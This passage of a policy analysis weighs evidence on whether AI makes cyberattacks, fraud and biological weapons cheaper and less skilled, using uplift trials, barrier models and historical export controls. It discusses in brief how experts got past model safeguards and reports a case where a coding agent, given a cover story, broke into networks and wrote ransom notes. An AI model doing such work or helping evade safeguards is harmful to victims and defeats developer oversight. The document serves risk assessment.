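Defenders benefit from falling prices too. Someone about to publish a smart contract could pay $1.22 to have a model examine it, while the attacker in the experiment had to pay for 2,849 examinations to find two flaws. The advantage is smaller for older contracts, because many cannot be changed after publication. In the phishing study, Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected well over 90 percent of phishing emails with few false alarms, so the kind of model that makes personalized phishing emails cheap can also help filter them.

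Once a fix for a flaw is available, a website owner must still install it, and may first need to check that it does not break anything. If AI makes flaws cheaper to find but does not speed up installation, defenders will publish more fixes, and attackers can use each one to locate the flaw. Cheaper defence could therefore increase both how often owners must race to install a fix before attackers exploit the flaw and their chance of doing so in time.

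So far, the effect on victims is hard to see. Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, cited Epoch data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This is evidence against an immediate surge, but the data would also look flat if defenders were keeping pace, criminals were slow to adopt new tools, or victims had not yet discovered or reported the attacks.

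Criminals may also need more time and effort to use AI than honest customers do, because a closed model's safeguards can block harmful requests and the developer can close their accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for the second.

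That increase adds a lot of work to a single attempt, but much less per attempt if the same method works repeatedly. Seven hours of work spread over 1,000 attempts is about 25 seconds each. The safeguards are more effective if the developer notices the misuse early and blocks the method, because the attacker then has to start again.

Open models limit how much safeguards can add to the price. Suppose an attempt costs $10 on a closed model, plus $500 of work to get past its safeguards. The criminal pays $510 until an open model can do the same job for $30, and then pays $30 however strong the closed model's safeguards are. If open models remain six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, safeguards on the leading models can keep a new kind of attack expensive for roughly that long.

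## Skill: how much expertise AI replaces

The third premise of the cost collapse argument holds that harmful acts are coming to require less skill, as well as less money and time. Skill matters because a criminal who cannot act on a model's answers gains little from them, however cheap the model is. The evidence that AI can replace expertise is strong for computer work but much weaker for laboratory work.

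### Four kinds of expertise

A person attempting something difficult needs to know the relevant facts, plan the steps in a workable order, and judge whether each result is right before going on. They may also need manual skills gained through practice.

Facts and plans can be written down, so a model can supply them. On a test of practical virology questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent and human experts 22 percent, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

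Hands-on skill is part of tacit knowledge, which Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defines as technique that is hard to put into words, such as recognizing a subtle visual cue, and know-how that nobody has written down. A model can describe a technique, but the user still has to practise it.

Judgement is easier to supply in some fields than in others. A hacker usually learns within seconds whether a program has opened the intended file, while a biologist may wait days for a result and then not know which step went wrong. Anyone who relies on a model must also judge its advice, and a novice may not know enough to notice a mistake.

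These gaps in the user's skill matter less if the AI does the work itself. A coding agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. In biology, AI can do this only for the part of the work that happens on a computer. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how a preview of the company's Mythos model designed small proteins to attach to chosen targets, with minimal human involvement. When the model worked on one target at a time, 35 percent of its designs succeeded. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic puts the usual rate in the field at 10 to 15 percent. Two outside firms had to make and test the proteins, which still takes weeks.

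### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures how much better people perform with AI than without it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, so any difference in talent or determination between the groups is due to chance. The control group has ordinary internet access because a real offender would have it too. The researchers choose the main outcome in advance so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. If 20 of 100 people complete a task with AI and 10 of 100 do so without it, the success rate is twice as high with AI.

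Such trials were rare until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. That trial had 8 to 10 people in each group.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

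The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They could also use GPT-5, which OpenAI released about two weeks before the study ended. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 people had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who graded the results did not know which group anyone was in.

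The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it, and five without.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the last row is significant, and that row excludes the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. When Hong and colleagues counted everyone, AI made no significant difference to the success rate on any single task.

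AI may still have had an effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the main ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI users being anywhere from about a quarter as likely to finish as people without AI to more than two and a half times as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people finished that a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 percent of the time.

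Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group got that far. They estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the combined model is weaker evidence than the main outcome because they fitted it only after seeing how few people had finished.

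Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted, on average, that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the control group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated how well novices would do with or without AI, and they expected AI to more than double the success rate.

The trial may understate what a determined attacker could do. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and could not study the subject at home, whereas a terrorist might spend years on it. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to obtain the equipped laboratory and materials that Hong and colleagues supplied, and join the tasks into one project, which no participant had to do.

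### Whether hands or judgement held the novices back

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

Other results suggest that hands-on skill mattered less than expected. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves. Far fewer people completed a task that depended on choosing the right design and materials, where the models often gave wrong answers. AI users asked for materials sooner than the control group but chose correctly about as often. At least in this task, they seem to have lacked the knowledge to spot bad advice.

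Anthropic had seen something similar in a 2024 laboratory pilot with only eight people. It found no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well at the basic tasks, including those without AI. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further, arguing that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. We can't infer from a single success how many others tried and failed, and making explosives takes different skills from growing a virus. But if hands-on skill is a weaker barrier than most people assume, more of the protection comes from people's lack of knowledge, and AI is better at supplying knowledge than skill.

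*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but nearly all their participants were beginners, and they could check this only for the task of growing cells. If the review is right, AI will first increase the number of capable people among biology graduates, and researchers who test only novices will detect the increase late.

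### Larger gains on a screen

AI helped novices much more when the whole task was on a computer. In a trial reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. They still got more than four-fifths of the work wrong. The paper's headline figure, that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI (interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy rates.

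*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. On a long-form virology test, AI made no clear difference. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The user was often the limiting factor, so an AI system that needs less from its user could close that gap even without any more knowledge.

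Planning falls between answering questions and working in a laboratory. Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with only the internet scored 25 percent on average. The *Risk Report* gives the improvement with three models, all from the first half of 2025:

- *Claude Sonnet 3.7:* 1.53 times the control group's score
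- *Claude Sonnet 4:* 1.70 times
- *Claude Opus 4:* 2.53 times

This is one of the few cases in which a developer has repeated the same kind of trial with successive models, and the uplift grew each time. However, the groups were small. Opus 4 is also a larger type of model than the other two, so the increase does not reflect progress over time alone. Every participant who used Opus 4 still made at least one mistake that Anthropic classed as a critical failure.

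Anthropic had set the threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times, or a score of 70 percent. Participants with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, give or take 13 points, so the model could have been above or below the threshold.

### Two hacking campaigns

For hacking, the best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's reports on misuse of its own models. The low-skilled criminal who extorted 17 organizations gave a coding agent instructions and a cover story. Jackson and colleagues describe how the agent scanned thousands of entry points to company networks, broke in, stole passwords and data, and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. The criminal did not have to learn how to do this work because the agent did it.

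In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign against government agencies and technology companies. Jackson and colleagues see a turning point between the first case and this one, from AI that assists people to agents that attack with little supervision.

However, only the extortion case is direct evidence about skill. The spying campaign mainly shows that AI saves labour, because a state-sponsored group presumably has skilled hackers already. If AI does 80 percent of the work, the same staff could in principle run five times as many operations, or ten times as many if it does 90 percent. Whether an unskilled person could have run the campaign depends on the remaining 10 to 20 percent of the work, which may have included the hardest decisions.

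Both reports show that AI can do these things outside a test, against organizations that had not agreed to take part. Neither can show how much difference the AI made, because there is no comparison group. Without AI, the extortionist might have bought ready-made hacking tools and still reached twelve organizations, or might have reached none. We also don't know how many equally unskilled people tried the same thing and failed. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects on its own service, so a rise in reported cases might mean more crime, better detection or more customers. The two campaigns also had different perpetrators with different aims, so the contrast between them doesn't measure progress.

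Incident reports in biology have similar limits. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern were evading its access controls, not that a Claude-enabled attack was imminent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* argues that such reports move the debate from hypothetical misuse to actual attempts. That is fair, but the people in those two cases already had scientific training, so the cases provide little evidence about whether AI can replace it.

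### How companies judge the uplift

Developers have to choose safeguards before the evidence is complete. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold concerns help for people with a basic technical background, and its statements about that threshold have become firmer. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. In the *Risk Report* of February 2026, it wrote that its best-protected models "potentially" did. Anthropic said it was uncertain because it did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about tacit knowledge, and it could test only substitutes for the dangerous work.

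Later that year, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview. *RSP Evaluations*, which summarizes the assessment, lists the lower threshold as likely crossed. By July, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5 as having the abilities in question. Treating a model as dangerous is a decision about safeguards and doesn't mean that anyone has observed a novice succeed with the model's help.

The wording is firmer, but Anthropic does less of the measurement critics want. As of February 2026, it was applying its stronger safeguards to any model whose general capabilities were similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, as judged by automated tests. It kept the more expensive uplift trials for weaker models, which might not need the safeguards, and did not repeat the planning trial with Opus 4.6. That is a sensible way to decide which models get the safeguards, but it means the series of uplift figures ends at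 2.53. If a later model raised the figure to 4 or 5, Anthropic would have little reason to measure the change, because the safeguards would already be in place.

Anthropic still runs human trials for its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In one trial, people with PhDs used Opus 4.6 to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Their plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic considered an average of 1.8 or more enough to rule out the level of concern. Anthropic's later judgement on Mythos 5.1 also depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work, according to an outside review by MCNAIR.

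The two thresholds can also treat partial help very differently. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now thinks its models may significantly help the relevant actors with novel weapons. The models remain below the higher threshold because its reworded version requires a model to be able to substitute for scarce experts. A model that halved the time a team needed from such an expert would make the team's work easier but still fall below that threshold.

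Experts outside the companies are also worried. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security specialists, 70 percent of whom thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main danger was that AI would lower the barrier for less skilled actors. These opinions deserve some weight, but informed people can overestimate how much AI helps a beginner, as the forecasts for the laboratory trial showed.

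### What a yes-or-no trial can miss

Suppose that 5 percent of people can complete a difficult task without AI, and that each year's models multiply the success rate of people with AI by 1.4. Researchers run a new trial every year, with 75 people in each group, and report only whether the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The table gives the approximate chance that they find a significant difference.

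| Year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7% | 13% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 58% |
| 4 | 5% | 19% | 86% |

The answer would probably be no in the first two years and yes by the fourth. Someone reading the headlines might think AI had suddenly become dangerous, even though it had improved by the same proportion every year. A trial would need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the first year's rise.

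Repeating one protocol would reveal much more than any single trial. Over four years, the control groups would include 300 people, which would allow a precise estimate of the success rate without AI, and analysts could test whether the AI groups' results rose steadily. They could also record how far each person got and how long it took. Hong and colleagues learned more from those measures than from counting the nine people who finished.

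The tasks, the grading and the type of volunteer would have to stay the same from year to year. Even then, the success rate might rise partly because people had become better at using AI. Researchers could check for this by giving one group the same old model every year. If that group also improved, newer models could not be the whole reason for the rise.

One of the laboratory trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), proposes running large trials about every six months, or a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models are released. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. Later trials should be quicker to set up, and adding another model costs little once participants are recruited. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cited the trial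 of mid-2025 models for its evidence on novices in the laboratory.

Trials every six months would also leave a gap between each release and the next results. Under METR's proposal, this is acceptable if misuse during the gap is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards once the results arrive. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot tighten that model's safeguards later.

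## When one remaining barrier is enough

Reducing the money, time or skill that a crime requires will create more criminals only if nothing else stops them, so the fourth premise of the cost collapse argument is that no other barrier prevents the harm. This premise is the most open to objection, because AI lowers some barriers much more than others, and one that it hardly affects may be enough to prevent the harm. How much protection that barrier gives depends on how it combines with the others.

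### Three ways barriers can combine

In a weakest-link model, an actor must clear every barrier, so the number of people who can act depends only on the hardest one, called the binding constraint. In the invoice fraud, this was the untraceable bank account, which only 50 people could get. If AI raises the number of people who can write a convincing invoice from 2,000 to a million, still only 50 can commit the fraud.

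The change in writing skill still matters because it determines how many people could commit the fraud if the bank account stopped being a barrier. If someone began selling untraceable accounts to anyone, the number of capable fraudsters would jump from 50 to a million. Without AI, it would have risen only to 2,000. A gradual fall in one barrier can therefore have no visible effect for years, then a very large one when the remaining barrier is removed.

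A sum-of-times model suits a project whose parts are done one after another. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 are information work, such as reading and planning, and 20 are physical work. If AI makes the information work ten times faster, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, and someone with a month to spare could finish it. Another tenfold speedup would save only about seven more days, and no speedup of the information work would let someone finish in two weeks, because the physical work alone takes 20 days. In this model, a gradual decline in the time needed for information work matters a good deal at first but hardly at all later.

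In a chain model, each step has some chance of success and every step must succeed. The chance of completing the whole chain is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance of succeeding at that step after succeeding at all the earlier ones. With five steps at 50 percent each, about 3 percent of attempts succeed. If each step rises to 70 percent, about 17 percent do. No single step has changed much, and a small trial of one step could easily miss the difference, but an attempt is now more than five times as likely to succeed. The table compares this with a chain in which AI improves four steps and the fifth stays at 1 percent.

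| Chance at each improving step | All five steps improve | Fifth step stays at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.06% |
| 70% | 17% | 0.24% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.66% |
| 100% | 100% | 1% |

Even if the fifth step stays at 1 percent, raising the other four from 50 to 70 percent makes success almost four times as likely, whereas in a weakest-link model it would change nothing. But the overall chance of success still can't exceed 1 percent, which is much less reassuring if 10,000 people try than if ten do.

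A step is also a weaker barrier if there is more than one way past it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares developers' thresholds for hacking and biology, gives the example of an intruder who can enter a network through either a phishing email or a software flaw. If each route works 10 percent of the time, independently of the other, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent. If AI raises one route to 50 percent and the other stays at 10 percent, that chance rises to 55 percent. An analyst who counts only one route will underestimate the risk.

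The number of steps in the chain affects who is most likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled biological risk as a chain of steps attempted by a few powerful actors and many weak ones. For example, if one strong actor succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time and 1,000 weak actors each succeed 30 percent of the time, the strong actor can expect about 59 times as many successes over ten steps as the weak actors combined. Over three steps, the weak actors combined can expect about 37 times as many as the strong actor. A technology that lets people skip steps can therefore move most of the danger from experts to amateurs.

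Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. As Montague (2023) points out, they accepted that one much harder step might overturn their conclusion about which actors are most dangerous. People who study biological AI tools disagree about the same issue. According to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), Peppin and colleagues hold that such a tool adds to real-world risk only if it can affect the chain on its own. The paper replies, citing Sandberg and Nelson, that easing several steps raises the chance of success. That is correct, but the increase may be negligible if one step remains nearly impossible.

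### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon requires materials, equipment and hands-on work as well as information. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* observes that even very large gains at the information stages may not raise overall success much while the physical stages remain so difficult. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that governments have traditionally tried to prevent such weapons by controlling access to hazardous materials and enforcing safety rules in laboratories.

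Al-Qaeda had money and intent, and it invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s. Yet it has never shown a serious operational capability, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin write in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). This is consistent with some other barrier having stopped it, but doesn't show which one.

Specialists disagree about this too. Many of the specialists interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) said that no single technical step would block every attempt. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (Olvera) reports two specialists' estimates of how many people in American universities have the skill and access to misuse the genetic code of a virus. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 and the other 40 to 70. They differed mainly over how hard one laboratory stage is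 and whether anyone would notice unauthorized work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to assess how far material barriers still constrain people who want these weapons. The laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant advantage could not settle this, because the researchers supplied the materials and equipment.

The barrier that matters most also depends on the actor. A novice lacks almost everything, but a state programme may already have the laboratory, staff and materials and lack only one kind of expertise, which a model might supply. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who think AI companies concentrate too much on the lone terrorist and leave states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". If they are right,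 AI companies are focusing on the people whom physical barriers do the most to stop.

### Intrusion and fraud

Breaking into a computer network is mostly digital work, so AI can improve nearly every step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compiles results from a simulated 32-step network attack. None of the earlier models it lists completed the attack, but two models released in April 2026 did: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

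In a chain this long, small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase the chance of completing the attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that succeeded at each step 95 percent of the time would complete the attack in about 19 percent of attempts. At just over 98 percent per step, it would complete 60 percent. Ten attempts per model are too few for precise figures. Every model also started from the same fixed point of entry, so the results do not cover gaining initial access.

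The chain model may understate the damage from hacking, because an intruder who fails at a late step can still do harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats each stage of an attack as either succeeding or failing, but notes that a partial success could, for example, raise the victim's recovery costs.

Ordinary cybercriminals have gained less from AI than these results might suggest. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels and found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. Beginners already had ready-made scripts and found little use for AI coding tools. So skill had largely stopped limiting this kind of crime before language models arrived. The study came out in March, a month before the first models that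 completed the simulated attack, so it may not show what newer agents can do for criminals.

Hughes and colleagues identify a key barrier to growth in the duller work of administration, managing customers and cashing out, which means turning the proceeds of a crime into usable money. Police, banks and other companies try to make cashing out harder. A gang that can move only ten payments a week gains little from deceiving a hundred victims instead of ten, although it can choose the ten who will pay most. If deception becomes cheaper, the gang's income therefore grows, but more slowly than the number of people it deceives. Hughes and colleagues found the clearest effects of AI in schemes that criminals had already automated, such as social media bots, manipulation of search results and some romance scams.

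Cashing out is no protection against spies or saboteurs, who do not need to turn a break-in into money.

### Why easy attacks are rare

Some acts of violence require almost no money, time or skill, yet very few people commit them. According to START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, the United States has had fewer than 25 terrorist attacks in many recent years, compared with about 13,000 homicides and 360,000 robberies a year. The main limit on simple attacks must be something other than capability.

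Intent may be enough of a barrier on its own, because very few people who approve of violence will commit it. In RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017), Brian Jenkins used opinion polls to estimate that about 60,000 men in the United States might hold favourable views of violent jihadist groups. Twenty-five homegrown jihadists carried out attacks in the nearly 16 years after September 11, 2001, or about one for every 2,400 of the men in his estimate. A favourable answer in a poll is a poor measure of intent, which is partly Jenkins's point.

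Deterrence is another barrier. Jenkins reports that authorities uncovered more than three-quarters of jihadist plots in the United States, and that fear of informants keeps conspiracies tiny. Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, give policing less credit. They examined 124 Islamist plots in the United States up to 2017, of which 27 went ahead in some form and ten killed people. Most of the plotters police stopped were inept, and a determined attacker can always find an unprotected target. Mueller and Stewart conclude that terrorism is rare outside war zones largely because "terrorists don't exist there".

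The disagreement matters because AI could probably weaken deterrence more easily than it could create intent. Schneier (2010), in *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?*, writes that conspiracies are hard to hold together and that plotters easily make mistakes. A plotter who used AI in place of accomplices would have to trust fewer people and would be less likely to meet an informant. More plots might then succeed if Jenkins is right, but if Mueller and Stewart are right, there are few plotters for AI to help.

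CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects propaganda and recruitment to be among terrorists' most important uses of AI. These uses could increase the number of people who intend to cause harm, but the paper predicts a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect. The CTC Sentinel article is more skeptical, describing radicalization as a messy process that depends on human relationships and finding no research on how to automate it.

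People who do intend violence also choose among methods. Olvera argues that biological weapons are hard to make and are also bad weapons, because the attacker cannot control when or where a disease spreads. AI makes conventional attacks easier to plan too, so it may not make biological attacks more attractive by comparison. Terrorists have mostly kept to simple methods even when the work is digital. Despite many years of official warnings, no known destructive cyberattack can be confidently attributed to a terrorist organization, according to an article in CTC Sentinel.

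### If would-be offenders are few

The cost collapse argument is weaker for most crimes because few people intend to commit them, but this weakens it less for a crime that could kill millions. Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimated the chance that a lone attacker, or a group of up to five, would start an epidemic. In one scenario, AI helps with planning and adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can do the necessary laboratory work.

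| Worldwide estimate | Without this help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic from such an attack, per year | 0.15% | About 1% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

Intent is extremely rare in both columns. Righetti assumes that even among biologists with laboratory doctorates, only about 0.3 in a million would try in a given year. On his figures, an attempt by someone able to engineer a virus would occur about once every 130 years without AI and once every 20 years with it. Almost none of the 981,000 would ever try, but expected deaths would still rise sevenfold.

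Righetti assumes that lowering other barriers can also increase intent. In his AI scenario, he doubles the rate of attempts by people without biology doctorates, because someone who expects three months of work and a 20 percent chance of success is more likely to try than someone who expects a year of work and a 1 percent chance.

These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for the annual chance with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, and the 11 experts and forecasters who reviewed his work gave a median of 0.6 percent. Nobody can check the model against past attacks of this kind, because there have been none. The scenario also assumes a gain in laboratory skill that no trial has yet shown. Still, it shows that when offenders are few, the argument depends on both a very large harm per success and a real increase in the number of people able to cause it.

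### When several barriers fall together

Critics can agree that physical barriers matter but argue that AI may remove them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists several examples. CRISPR-GPT plans gene-editing experiments for researchers who are not experts. Virtual Lab, a set of AI agents, used biological software to design 92 small antibodies against the COVID-19 virus, which passed laboratory tests. LabOS connects AI agents to smart glasses and robots that help people at the lab bench.

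These are all legitimate research tools, and none has shown that AI can take someone through every stage of making a weapon. But they do show that AI has begun to help with design, planning and hands-on work at the same time, so an analyst should not assess a change in one step as if the others stayed the same. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that the physical barriers are a real constraint now but are weakening, and that any reassurance they provide is temporary. There is better evidence that they are weakening than of how fast, since nobody has repeatedly measured how hard the physical stages are.

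Outsourcing can remove a physical barrier without any advance in robotics, because an actor who lacks equipment can pay someone who has it. Hughes and colleagues describe how, since the 2000s, cybercriminals have divided their work among specialists who sell access to hacked systems or rent out networks of infected computers. A newcomer can buy these services instead of learning each part of the trade. Specialists could sell cashing out in the same way, and many fraudsters could then pay to get past a barrier that stops most of them.

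In biology, the evidence for outsourcing comes from lawful work. Anthropic, for example, relied on outside firms to make the proteins that its Mythos model designed. But a supplier can ask what an order is for and refuse it, so someone who outsources needs a willing or careless supplier instead of equipment. The strength of this barrier depends on how carefully suppliers check their customers, and one careless firm may be enough to get past it.

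### Where the premise holds

The premise is strongest for harms that people can cause almost entirely by computer, with nothing scarce needed at the final step, such as identifying anonymous critics or spying on poorly defended networks. AI can lower every technical barrier to these acts, so the main remaining obstacles are the victim's defences and the small chance of punishment. For fraud, the premise holds until criminals reach the limit of what they can cash out. Cheaper AI should therefore lead to more attempts and somewhat larger losses, but the losses should not grow in proportion to the fall in cost.

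The concern about gradual falls in cost, time and skill does not hold for simple violent attacks, where capability was never the limiting factor. It also appears not to hold for biological attacks by novices, who still need materials, equipment and practical skill. It is more plausible for people who already have a laboratory and lack only knowledge. The remaining protection against them is that very few want to start an epidemic and that others may notice if they try.

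## Earlier technologies whose controls were overtaken by falling costs

Long before AI developers wrote capability thresholds, governments set limits on computers, missiles and police surveillance, and in each case something the rule did not cover became cheap. Enough time has passed to see whether the limits kept working and, in some cases, whether their failure did much harm. The outcomes vary more than the cost collapse argument suggests.

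### Computer exports

The United States has long restricted exports of powerful computers because engineers can use them to design weapons and break codes. In the 1990s, an exporter needed a licence for any machine above a limit stated in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of how fast one computer could calculate in theory. From 1996, the limit depended on the destination. The most disputed group, tier 3, included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, lists the successive limits.

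| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a high-performance computer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a high-performance computer |
| 1996 | 2,000 / 7,000 | Tier 3, military / civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 / 12,300 | Tier 3, military / civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
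| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |

Between 1996 and 2002, the limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. Officials raised it repeatedly because ordinary computers kept reaching it. By 2004, most new desktop machines ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so an exporter would have needed a licence under the 1996 rules to sell any of them to the Chinese military.

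The limit was meant to mark a danger, but officials justified each increase by what buyers could already get, and nobody added up the increases. In August 2000, they expected computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The law also required the President to assess every military use of computers up to the new limit and the effect on national security. *Export Controls* (2000), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the President's report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses and did not assess the security effect of any of them.

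The rule also applied to each machine separately, although buyers could link ordinary computers into a cluster. By 2000, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. GAO called the control system "ineffective" for this reason and quoted a warning from a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". A report covered in Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001) recommended abandoning the MTOPS limits and protecting specialized national security software instead.

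The increase to 190,000 in January 2002, by contrast, came too early. Officials justified it by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would soon be common. According to IT World Canada, GAO later surveyed ten companies and found only one with such a system. Regulators who expect costs to fall can therefore give up a control too soon.

In 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), published in the Federal Register, conceded that MTOPS had "significant shortcomings". But GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had again failed to assess how the new limit would affect national security.

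That omission makes it hard to say how much harm followed. The evidence that the limits stopped working is much stronger than the evidence that anyone built a weapon as a result. In 1999, a Select Committee of the House of Representatives judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work but did not need them to design warheads. Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons centre. Other barriers remained. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that simulating a nuclear explosion also requires data from real tests, which only a few countries have and all of them guard. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster is harder to run than to build.

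The computer limits are a closer match for compute thresholds than for capability thresholds. MTOPS measured computing speed, an input that could be used for weather forecasts or for work on warheads. A test of whether a model can plan an attack measures something closer to the harm, so better hardware alone will not make it outdated. The problem of clusters is more relevant to capability thresholds, because a developer that tests one copy of a model may learn little about what a thousand copies can do together. Regulators have since applied that lesson to hardware. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how US rules on AI chips came to include computing power per unit of chip area, which covers smaller chips that are as efficient as the most powerful ones.

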